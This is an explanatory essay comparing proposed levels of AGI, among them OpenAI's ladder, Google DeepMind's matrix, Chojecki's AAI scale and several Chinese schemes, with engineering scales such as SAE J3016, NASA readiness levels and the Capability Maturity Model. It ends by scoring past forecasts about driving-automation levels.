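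OpenAI's charter sets three conditions for AGI: autonomy, performance better than people's, and breadth across most of the economy. No level of the ladder combines them. Level 3 involves some autonomy but sets no standard of performance. Level 5 requires a great deal of work but not a wide range of it, so a system that ran an entire call centre could reach it and still fall short of the charter's definition because it was useless for most other jobs. A system might also meet that definition without reaching Level 5, by outperforming people in most occupations, because most paid work doesn't involve inventing anything or coordinating a whole company.

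OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Its older web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

Goldman suspected that the omission was deliberate. In 2024 OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could license, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. Labeling a particular level "AGI" might have caused a dispute between the two companies. She also thought that "on the cusp of Level 2" was a convenient position to announce, since it made OpenAI look neither slow nor reckless. Her guess about motives is plausible, but she had no inside evidence for it.

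The contract can't be the whole explanation for the vagueness about AGI, which remained after the commercial reason for it had gone. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling reporters that September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman also welcomed them to "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Brockman's statement came with no particular definition, test or threshold.

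### The ladder as a product roadmap

Most of these objections apply only if the ladder is meant to measure something. Its best defence is that it works as a plan for a series of products. A restaurant that serves lunch might plan to add dinner, then deliveries, then branches in other cities. These steps differ in kind and could come in another order, but the plan still helps staff prepare and gives investors an idea of what their money will buy. OpenAI's levels can be useful in the same way. An engineer or a customer would learn more about the next product from "Agents" than from "the 90th percentile of skilled adults". A roadmap also suits predictions like Altman's, quoted by TIME in January 2025, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

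Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and hoped the levels would give people a more specific idea of how far AI had progressed than arguing over whether a system was AGI. The levels are loosely defined too, but they can do this better than the single term because people can at least see which achievement is in dispute.

If the ladder is defended as a roadmap, however, reaching Level 3 means only that OpenAI has a product of that kind, not that the product has met any standard. OpenAI also invited people to treat the levels as standards when it said they were for tracking progress and compared Level 2 systems with people who hold doctorates.

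On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is much more like a measuring instrument than the five levels are. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well, on average, a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and that a lower score is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of his figures, from tests on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using perplexity, alongside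 other evaluations, to set shared capability thresholds. It does not mention the five levels.

Unlike the ladder, perplexity is a single quantity that anyone with the model and the test data can calculate. But Pachocki concedes that it does not map directly onto tasks, so a customer can't tell from a score of 0.76 whether the model can book a flight. He also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A chatbot could therefore move up a level on OpenAI's ladder, to Reasoner, while its perplexity stayed the same.

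## Which other level schemes exist, and how do they differ?

Some schemes from other researchers and companies require a machine to either have a body, hold good values or improve itself to reach the higher levels. Google DeepMind's matrix and OpenAI's ladder require none of these. Other schemes grade only breadth, and one tries to replace verbal definitions with numeric thresholds that an auditor could check.

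### Bodies and values

Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence proposed the Tong Test in 2023. A tester places an agent with a simulated body in a virtual world, where it has to deal with objects and people. Five levels rank both what the agent can do and the values that guide its choices. The researchers think a general intelligence should cope with tasks that nobody listed in advance and set tasks for itself. For example, an agent that values a clean floor might see spilled milk and fetch a cloth without being told to. In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child whose abilities it compared to those of a three- or four-year-old.

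Most tests of language models begin with a question, so a model can score highly without noticing for itself that something needs doing. The Tong Test does check for this, but it is poorly suited to current systems. Someone would have to connect a theorem-proving chatbot to a virtual body before it could take the test, and it might then get a low grade only because it is bad at picking up cups. Testers also have to decide which values deserve a higher level. One who prizes obedience and one who prizes initiative could disagree about how to grade the agent with the cloth.

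In December 2024, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roadmap that grades AI systems by trustworthiness. Its five levels cover, in order, whether people can trust a system's perception, reasoning, decisions, autonomous action and collaboration. The researchers also propose an "AI-45° law", under which capability and safety should advance together, along the diagonal of a chart that plots one against the other. A model that became much better at planning with no matching gain in safety would leave the diagonal, although it might well move up Google DeepMind's scale.

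### Self-improvement as the top step

Chinese companies have produced scales much closer to OpenAI's. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, described one in 2024 that starts with language at L1 and adds reasoning at L2, tool use at L3 and self-learning at L4. At L5, AI surpasses people in every area and works on questions such as the origin of the universe. Zhipu presented AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone for its user, as a step towards L3.

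In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu said AI was then in the second stage. He expected third-stage AI to learn directly from raw data about the physical world, but he did not require it to have a body or good values. The emphasis on values and embodiment therefore comes from two research institutes and is not typical of Chinese schemes in general.

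In the academic survey *How Far Are We From AGI*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) define three levels, also with self-improvement at the top. An Embryonic AGI matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks, and they put GPT-4, then among the strongest models, at this level. A Superhuman AGI can fully replace people in real-world tasks. An Ultimate AGI, which they think may be unattainable, can take a vague goal and develop itself further without human help.

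The paper illustrates the levels with a personal assistant. At Level 1, it might suggest code that the programmer has to check. At Level 2, it also writes the tests and supervises the program's release. At Level 3, one assistant directs several of these specialized assistants after a brief instruction and offers the user alternatives with their pros and cons.

A table adds seventeen criteria to the definitions. A system must meet three of them for Level 1, ten for Level 2 and all seventeen for Level 3. The table does not quite match the text. In the text, Level 2 systems may be creative and can make complex decisions, but the table reserves both abilities for Level 3. Feng and colleagues also count Go as a specialised domain in which AI has reached Level 2, although the table requires systems at that level to generalise knowledge across domains, which no Go program can do. They list the qualities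 a good test would have but do not provide one.

Level 3 also requires strong alignment with the values of both users and society, so it describes a desirable machine. A system that redesigned itself without help but ignored everyone's interests would stay at Level 2, even if it were more capable and far more dangerous than anything else there. Including values makes sense if the levels describe a goal, and Feng and colleagues want to guide responsible development. But it makes the levels a poor warning of danger, because the most worrying systems would get a reassuringly low grade.

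### Finer steps of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to Google DeepMind's two columns, propose five degrees of generality above zero. An agent at G.1 can do one task, such as playing a single game, and one at G.2 can do a set of closely related tasks, such as playing several board games. G.3 covers several domains that need different abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at G.3.

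Google DeepMind's matrix puts AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the same column, whereas this scheme would presumably put AlphaZero one step above AlphaGo, at G.2. But G.3 is still very wide, running from a handful of domains to almost half of them, and nobody can tell when a system passes the halfway mark without an agreed list of domains.

The scale also sets no clear standard of quality. It places ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, a level whose name includes the word "mastery", which overstates the model's ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly compensate by grading three other properties separately: autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is how much an agent can change its surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on all three. Having a physical body affects only the efficacy grade. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same grade, E.3, as one with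 complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned all these grades by judgment and say that consistent measurement needs further work.

The General-Level scale, which Hao Fei and colleagues published in 2025, comes with a test. It grades multimodal models, which handle images, video or sound as well as text. Level 1 is for specialists and Level 2 is for models that cover many kinds of task. At Level 3, a model has to beat the best specialist programs at their own tasks in either understanding or generating content, at Level 4 in both, and at Level 5 in language too. Fei and colleagues assume that a broad model can do this only if what it learned from one kind of task helps it with another. They tested more than 100 models on over 700 tasks, and none reached Level 5.

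These levels compare models with other software, so a high level doesn't imply that a model matches people. Beating a specialist model also doesn't prove that skills carried over between tasks, because the broad model may be larger or may have had more training examples for that task.

### A scale with numeric gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tried to make every level checkable. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with other agents, embodiment, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput, which is the amount of good work done per dollar.

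Each axis has its own formula. For autonomy, a tester counts the actions an agent takes without interruption and divides by a cap. An agent that takes 60 actions on every task, against a cap of 100, has a raw score of 0.6. The tester then rescales the raw score between two anchors, typically a well-tuned language-model agent at the lower end and a team of experts at the upper end. A final score of 0 means the agent is no better than the lower anchor, and 1 means it is at least as good as the upper anchor.

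The scores combine into a single index:

C = (∏ x^(w_x))^(1/W)

Here x is the score on each axis, w_x is that axis's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. This weighted geometric mean penalises systems with uneven scores. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A zero on any axis makes the index zero.

Chojecki also measures how efficiently a system improves itself:

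κ = dC/dr

In this formula, r is the cost of the resources the agent uses. If the agent's index rises from 0.40 to 0.42 while it spends $1,000, κ averages 0.02 per $1,000. The levels combine κ with thresholds on the axes, and the main ones are as follows.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| AAI-0: Fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted tasks; almost no planning; fails after minor changes to its environment |
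| AAI-1: Agentic language model | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on limited tasks; planning of at least 0.3; at least three tools, with 60% success under mild changes; no self-revision |
| AAI-2: Self-improving AI | κ above zero for seven days running in at least one domain; some self-revision; passes the maintenance audit |
| AAI-3: "Baby AGI" | κ above a set threshold in several domains; planning of at least 0.7; coordination of at least 0.5; memory for projects of 30 days or more; passes the expansion audit |
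| AAI-4: Full AGI | Matches human professionals in every family of tasks; planning of at least 0.9; coordination of at least 0.7; sustained κ; costs competitive with expert teams; passes both audits |
| AAI-5: Superintelligence | Beats expert teams by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks; at least 0.9 on coordination, accuracy about the world and economic throughput; keeps adding tools and improving itself |

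To pass the maintenance audit, a system must keep at least 80% of its index for a week, without anyone repairing it, while testers change websites and software libraries around it. To pass the expansion audit, it must find and install a new kind of tool and perform better as a result. Testers then disable the tool. If the gain remains, something else caused it and the system fails.

A worked example shows how Chojecki credits self-revision. An agent builds itself a new search index, and its score on a set of test questions rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, an unmodified copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the agent's gain is due to the change. The agent does almost all the work itself, so it gets an autonomy factor of 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 counts towards its self-revision score.

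These audits are the best part of the scheme. They distinguish an agent that improved itself from one that got easier questions or an engineer's help. Scales that define their levels in words have no such check. This scale contains several mistakes, but they are easy to find because it uses numbers.

AAI-0 and AAI-1 both require a self-revision score of zero, and a zero on any axis makes the index zero. The index therefore can't distinguish a simple script from a capable language-model agent. Chojecki's illustration, which uses invented scores, gives such an agent an index of 0.40, which is the ordinary average of its nine scores, but the formula would give zero.

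There is also a gap between AAI-1 and AAI-2. An agent that rewrites its own workflow and improves for three days fits no level, because AAI-1 excludes systems that revise themselves and three days is too short for AAI-2. Yet it is better than many systems at AAI-1.

Some of the numbers are missing or inconsistent. The threshold for κ at AAI-3 and AAI-4 has no value, because the auditor is supposed to set it in advance. The upper anchor is an expert team in one passage and a well-educated adult at or somewhat above the median in another, so a planning score of 0.9 could mean two very different things. Another gate requires at least 85% of the items a system retrieves to be correct and no more than 5% to be wrong. Since every item is either correct or wrong, the second condition already requires at least 95% to be correct.

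Someone would probably have noticed such errors if anyone had applied the scale. Chojecki describes six groups of tasks for OWA-Bench, a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. In one, an agent has to make a booking on a website whose layout keeps changing, and in another it builds and maintains a small piece of software for thirty days. He places no real system on the scale. One of his imaginary systems, the "Orchestrator", supposedly approaches AAI-3, but it falls short of the default threshold on eight of the nine axes listed for it.

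He also offers a proof that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-5 after using a finite amount of resources. The mathematics is sound enough, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. One is that every score below its threshold keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate as the system uses resources, which guarantees that the score eventually reaches the threshold. People disagree about whether real systems would keep improving like this or get stuck, and the proof assumes that they would keep improving.

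Sixteen days later, Chojecki (2025) revised the levels in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*. AAI-2 now describes broadly capable assistants with short memories, and sustained self-improvement first appears at AAI-4. AAI-0, which had required near-perfect autonomy on scripted tasks, now covers systems that need human oversight at every step. An ordinary assistant that could not improve itself might therefore be AAI-1 under the November definitions and AAI-2 under the December ones.

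### What the schemes disagree about

Level schemes differ as much in their human baseline as in the abilities they cover. One scheme from an internet forum compares AI with humanity as a whole and defines four phases by who would win a struggle for power. People would easily win in the first phase (below-human), probably win in the second (human-level), have about even odds in the third (moderately superhuman) and have no chance in the fourth (superintelligent). The forum writer treats the boundaries between phases as blurry and places the chatbots of the time in the first. These definitions focus on what many people fear most, but nobody could safely test them by staging such a struggle.

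The table below includes Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's scales for comparison.

| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | Human baseline | Body or values | Test | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Performance and breadth | 6 | Skilled adults | Neither | No agreed benchmark | Its authors, provisionally |
| OpenAI | Kinds of achievement | 5 | People with doctorates, at Level 2 | Neither | None published | OpenAI |
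| Tong Test | Abilities and values | 5 | Young children, informally | Both | Tasks in a virtual world | The testers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Trustworthiness | 5 | None set | Values | No single test | Nobody specified |
| Zhipu AI | Kinds of ability | 5 | People in general, at L5 | Neither | None published | Zhipu |
| Alibaba | AI's role in relation to people | 3 | People in general, at the last stage | Neither | None published | Its chief executive |
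| Feng and colleagues | Seventeen criteria | 3 | People doing the same tasks | Values, most strictly at Level 3 | None | Its authors |
| General-Level | Whether skills reinforce each other | 5 | None; specialist programs instead | Neither | Over 700 tasks | The benchmark score |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality | 6, including zero | The range of human cognitive tasks | Neither | None | Its authors |
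| Chojecki, November version | Ten axes and self-improvement | 6 | Expert teams or educated adults | Body optional | Described but not built | An auditor, in principle |
| Four phases | General capability and power | 4 | Humanity as a whole | Neither | None | The reader's judgment |

These differences can greatly change a system's grade. Suppose a system manages software projects, rewrites its own code to get better at it, has no body and ignores society's interests. Wu might place it at the start of his final stage. Feng and colleagues could not put it above Level 2, and it could not take the Tong Test until someone gave it a virtual body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would ignore the self-improvement and grade it by how many kinds of task it can do, which might put it as low as G.2.

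Schemes that reward self-improvement define it differently. Under Chojecki's November definitions, an agent can qualify for AAI-2 with small, lasting gains in a single domain, such as those from a better search index. Feng and colleagues require a system to take over its own development entirely. A developer could truthfully claim "self-improving AI" under the first definition while being far from meeting the second, so the claim means little unless the developer names the scale.

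Few people other than their creators seem to have used these schemes to grade anything. Google DeepMind's is the one that other researchers build on. Its six principles inspired Feng and colleagues' levels, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel developed their degrees of generality from it. Zhipu and Alibaba use their ladders mainly to present their own plans. General-Level has the best chance of wider use, because other developers can run its tasks on their own models and compare the results.

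## What did AGI levels borrow from driving automation and other engineering scales?

Engineers were grading their work on numbered levels long before anyone graded AI this way. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind modeled their AGI levels on the scale for driving automation, which also runs from 0 to 5. They chose it because they thought it had made self-driving cars easier to discuss clearly. They don't explain how the driving scale works, and it grades something quite different from skill.

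### Six ways to share the driving

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its driving levels in January 2014 in document J3016. It took most of them from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level for full automation. The detailed rules below come from the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

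The driving automation levels depend on three concepts. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes decisions about where and when to go. *Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. Someone or something must either keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a feature is built for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day.

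| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
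| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could reasonably drive |

The biggest practical differences are in the middle of the table. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the car alerts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the person can fall asleep. If nobody responds when a Level 4 feature reaches the end of the motorway, the car stops safely by itself.

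A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

### A robotaxi that never leaves the city

A hypothetical robotaxi service operates in one city, where the company has mapped every street. It keeps its cars below 70 km/h and takes them off the road when it snows. If a sensor fails while a passenger is asleep, the car pulls over, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. The car is at Level 4 of driving automation because it handles both the driving and the fallback. It is not at Level 5 because it can't continue through light snow or into the next town, as an ordinary driver could.

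A car could meet the definition of Level 5 and still be less safe than the Level 4 robotaxi. It might be able to go anywhere in the country that a typically skilled driver could, and stop by itself if something breaks, but brake late and misjudge junctions. Suppose that, even on the robotaxi's own streets, it crashes once every 500,000 km, while the robotaxi crashes once every 5 million. Both cars would keep their levels, because neither definition includes a crash rate.

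The same could be true of every Level 5 car anyone builds. The robotaxi's engineers can test it at the same junctions thousands of times and exclude whatever is too difficult, while the engineers of a Level 5 car have to prepare it for every mountain road. SAE International similarly notes that airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, which is technically much easier than Level 3 driving on open roads in bad weather.

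SAE International calls its driving automation levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers work as names and a higher level need not be better, more sophisticated or later to arrive. That is slightly too strong, since the levels are ordered by how much responsibility the system takes, though not by how well it drives. From level 0 to level 5, the system takes over more of the driver's job, and the last step removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

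The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International does not think any complete set of tests could establish a level, because the level describes who is supposed to do which part of the driving. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

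Outsiders can still challenge a label that doesn't match the design. If a feature sometimes needs a remote employee to perform the fallback, it is at Level 3, however the maker markets it. But the level can also depend on why a feature is limited, which can be harder to see than the limit itself. A car that stays within the United States only because its maker lacks permission to operate in Canada may count as Level 5, while an identical-looking car whose software couldn't handle driving in Canada might be only Level 4.

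SAE International also rules out fractions such as 2.5, because they make it unclear who is responsible. Carmakers in China nevertheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving", as City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports. "L2.9" sounds like a car that almost drives itself, but the driver must watch the road as closely as in any other Level 2 car. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted mode hit a stationary lorry in Jiangxi Province and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators mainly blamed his distraction and over-reliance on the system. The crash doesn't prove that advertising misled him, but it shows the danger of treating Level 2 as a higher level.

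### NASA's technology readiness levels

NASA mission managers need to know whether a new part is ready to go on a spacecraft. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a seven-step scale for this purpose in 1974, and the agency later extended it to nine steps. John Mankins, also of NASA, described the nine technology readiness levels in a widely used 1995 white paper. NASA's engineering rules list the documents a team must produce before claiming each level.

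| Level | What the team has done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Peer-reviewed research |
| 2 | Worked out an application | A description of its feasibility and benefits |
| 3 | Proved the concept by analysis and experiment | Results that confirm the key predictions |
| 4 | Made a component work in the laboratory | Test results that match predictions |
| 5 | Made it work in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber | Test results, and requirements for scaling it up |
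| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | Test results that match predictions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in its operating environment, usually space | Test results that match predictions |
| 8 | Qualified the finished system for flight | Test results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | Flown the system on a successful mission | Records of how it performed |

These levels measure how thoroughly a team has tested a technology, not how impressive it is. A simple valve that has flown for years is at Level 9, while a revolutionary engine that has only run in a laboratory might be at Level 4. The evidence also applies only to certain conditions, so under NASA's guidance, a proven part drops to Level 5 when engineers put it into a different design or environment, until they have checked it again.

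Critics object that a spacecraft can fail even if all its parts are ready. For example, a camera and a radio might both be at Level 9 and still interfere with each other. Because the readiness scale rates each technology alone, Brian Sauser and colleagues at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a separate scale in 2006 for how well components work together. Mankins himself had added a measure of difficulty in 1998, because a readiness level shows how far a technology has come but not how hard the next step will be. One project at Level 4 might need six months to reach Level 6, and another might need fifteen years.

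The European Union also adopted the scale for research funding in its Horizon 2020 programme, which covered many fields outside engineering. Mihály Héder, a Hungarian researcher, argued in 2017 that the levels became less concrete as they moved away from space programmes. Level 5, for example, requires testing in a "relevant environment", which has a fairly clear meaning for a part that must survive a vacuum but a much less clear one for a new teaching method. Vague wording also invites gaming, because an applicant for a grant open only to Level 5 projects has an incentive to call a classroom trial a relevant environment.

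Alison Olechowski, Steven Eppinger and Nitin Joglekar interviewed people who use the scale in several industries and described fifteen difficulties with it in 2015. Some came from the complexity of the systems, and others from how teams plan around the levels or carry out the assessments. So a scale that requires evidence still depends on someone's judgment of whether the evidence is good enough.

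### The Capability Maturity Model

The Capability Maturity Model grades organisations that write software. The US Department of Defense wanted a way to tell which contractors were likely to deliver working programs on time, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed one. Watts Humphrey, who had managed software development at IBM, led the early work, and the institute published the model in 1991. It has five levels:

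1. *Initial*: projects depend on individual effort, and results are hard to predict.
2. *Repeatable*: the organisation plans and tracks each project, so it can repeat earlier successes.
3. *Defined*: all projects follow a documented process that the whole organisation shares.
4. *Managed*: managers measure the process and the quality of the software.
5. *Optimizing*: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

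Every level above the first has a list of required practices, called key process areas. Level 2 has six, including project planning and control over different versions of a program. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy all of that level's requirements and those of every lower level. A company with excellent methods for preventing defects, a Level 5 practice, would stay at Level 1 if it had no proper project plans.

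A company bidding for Pentagon work couldn't simply declare its own level. Trained evaluators could visit, interview staff and inspect project records to see whether people followed the written procedures. This is a much stronger check than anything in J3016, but it covers how an organisation works rather than the software it produces, so a team could follow every procedure and still write a program that nobody wants.

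James Bach, a software tester, attacked the model on these grounds in an article for *American Programmer* in 1994. He pointed out that successful companies such as Microsoft and Apple would probably be at Level 1, because they did not manage their requirements as formally as Level 2 demands. He thought the model put too much weight on process and too little on talented people. He also warned that companies would pursue a higher level instead of better software.

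Bach's examples are not decisive, since a company can sell popular programs that arrive late and full of bugs. But his warning about incentives was sound. In 2004 Christopher Koch reported in *CIO* magazine that some suppliers exaggerated their levels, for example by presenting one division's level as the whole company's. Outside appraisals had not prevented this, because customers saw the level but not what the appraisers had examined.

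From 2000 onwards, the model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, let organisations choose to receive a separate grade for each process area. A customer could then see, for example, that an organisation was strong in testing but weak in planning.

### How far does the analogy carry?

Morris and colleagues mainly hoped to borrow a common language. The driving levels provide one for specialists. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report marking the tenth anniversary of SAE's effort, credits J3016 with establishing shared terms that helped the technology develop. Regulators also use the levels to specify which cars a rule covers. In August 2026 China issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Without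 the levels, its drafters would have had to describe those systems from scratch.

The public has found the language harder. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that the 2021 edition had to clarify the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) then replaced the short descriptions of the levels with plainer ones. Level 2, for example, became support for "steering AND speed", with constant supervision by the driver. Companies had also attached launch dates to the levels and missed many of those dates. The precedent therefore gives some reason to hope that shared levels will help experts and lawmakers talk to each other, but less reason to expect clear public debate.

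J3016 grades how driving is divided between a person and a machine, while Google DeepMind's matrix grades a machine's skill against people's. The separate autonomy table by Morris and colleagues is closer to J3016.

Morris and colleagues run into this difference when they translate one scale into the other. They say a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI on their scale, meaning it would outperform at least 99% of skilled drivers. J3016 doesn't imply this. It requires a Level 5 car to go wherever a typically skilled driver could, and a car might do that while driving no better than the median driver, which would make it only Level 2, or Competent, Narrow AI. Morris and colleagues may be right about the cars companies would dare to sell, but that prediction about the market doesn't follow from J3016's definition.

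| Scale | What it grades | Defined task or object | Stated conditions | Evidence for each step | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Division of driving between person and machine | The dynamic driving task | Yes | None required | The manufacturer |
| Technology readiness levels | How thoroughly a team has tested a technology | One named technology | Yes | Test results and other documents | The project team or its reviewers |
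| Capability Maturity Model | How an organisation develops software | Lists of required practices | The part of the organisation appraised | Interviews and project records | Trained appraisers |
| Google DeepMind | Performance and generality | No agreed list of tasks | No | No agreed benchmark | Its authors, provisionally |
| OpenAI | Kinds of achievement | None | No | None published | OpenAI |

The most serious weakness of the analogy is that AGI has no fixed task. SAE International lists the parts of driving and specifies what to leave out, so engineers who disagree about a car still agree on what driving involves. No comparable list exists for "most cognitive tasks", so two testers could accept every threshold on Google DeepMind's scale and still disagree about a system's level.

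AGI levels could adopt stated operating conditions much more easily. SAE International requires the description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to include both its level and its operational design domain. A developer could do the same for an AI system: "Expert at summarising English contracts of up to 50 pages, with access to a legal database." Similarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 could have one grade for people skilled at writing prompts and another for everyone else. NASA's practice also suggests that a system moved to new conditions should lose its grade until testers have checked it there.

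J3016 doesn't require any evidence, so the Chinese standard had to add that requirement. Under the Chinese standard, manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and show that the systems drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Morris and colleagues ask for a set of benchmarks at every level, which is closer to NASA's scale than to J3016, the one they cite.

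"Levels of AGI" could not have copied SAE International's method of assigning levels by the manufacturer's intention. A carmaker can decide that its system will handle every fallback and then build the car accordingly, so its intention indicates what the system can do. The developer of a general AI model does not choose its abilities in the same way, and often has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A company that intended to build an Expert AGI might have built a Competent one, so a level meant to describe ability has to be based on results.

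NASA's scale is also the better model because its steps build on one another, as Google DeepMind's percentile levels do. A technology has to work before it can be proven in flight. OpenAI's levels are more like those of J3016, because they differ in kind. But SAE International separates the J3016 levels by asking the same few questions about each feature, such as who watches the road and who takes over. OpenAI published no such questions for telling a Reasoner from an Agent, or an Innovator from an Organization.

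## How did forecasts tied to the driving-automation levels turn out?

Companies have been announcing dates for reaching the driving levels since 2016. Most early dates for Level 4, the level of a driverless taxi that stays within one city, were wrong by years. Nobody sells a Level 5 car. Two carmakers introduced Level 3, which lets drivers look away from the road, roughly on schedule, but the leading European brands shelved it in 2026. By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 15 American cities.

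### The record since 2016

BMW Group (2016) announced in July 2016 that it would work with the chipmaker Intel and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, to put fully autonomous cars on the streets by 2021. The announcement on Business Wire listed Level 3 ("eyes off") and "ultimately" Level 4 ("mind off") as the goals. The word "ultimately" gave BMW some leeway on Level 4, but the headline had no such qualifier.

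Six weeks later, in a press release that Electrek (2016) reproduced, Ford promised a high-volume Level 4 car for ride services in 2021. Alexander (2016), in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*, reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that private buyers would have to wait several more years. The table scores these two forecasts and eleven others against events up to late November 2026.

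| Date | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | BMW: Levels 3 and 4 in series production by 2021 | Level 3 in 2024; no Level 4 | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford: high-volume Level 4 car for ride services in 2021 | No such car | Missed |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla: a drive across the US with nobody touching the controls by the end of 2017 | No such drive in 2017 | Missed |
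| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco from 2022; closed in 2024 | Missed |
| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First service in June 2025 | Missed |
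| July 2020 | Musk: the basic functions of Level 5 complete in 2020 | Tesla's system stayed at Level 2 | Missed |
| September 2020 | Mercedes-Benz: Level 3 in the second half of 2021 | Approval in December 2021, sales from May 2022 | A few months late |
| November 2020 | Honda: Level 3 on sale by March 2021 | On sale in Japan in March 2021 | Met |
| December 2025 | Waymo: over 20 million trips in total by the end of the year | Waymo reported passing 20 million by February | Met |
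| December 2025 | Waymo: a million rides a week by the end of 2026 | About 357,000 a week in California in September | Open, but doubtful |
| July 2026 | Waymo: public rides "soon" in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa | Riders in all four by October | Met |
| October 2026 | Tesla: its two-seat Cybercab in Dallas in November | Public rides from 19 November | Met |

The forecasts that came true were mostly for the next few weeks or months. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) describes one, but a company that already has cars in Dallas can largely decide for itself when to open there, so the launch shows that Tesla kept a promise more than that it predicted well. The recent forecasts were also easy to check because they gave numbers of rides and cities instead of levels, but the forecast of a million Waymo trips a day was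 still wrong.

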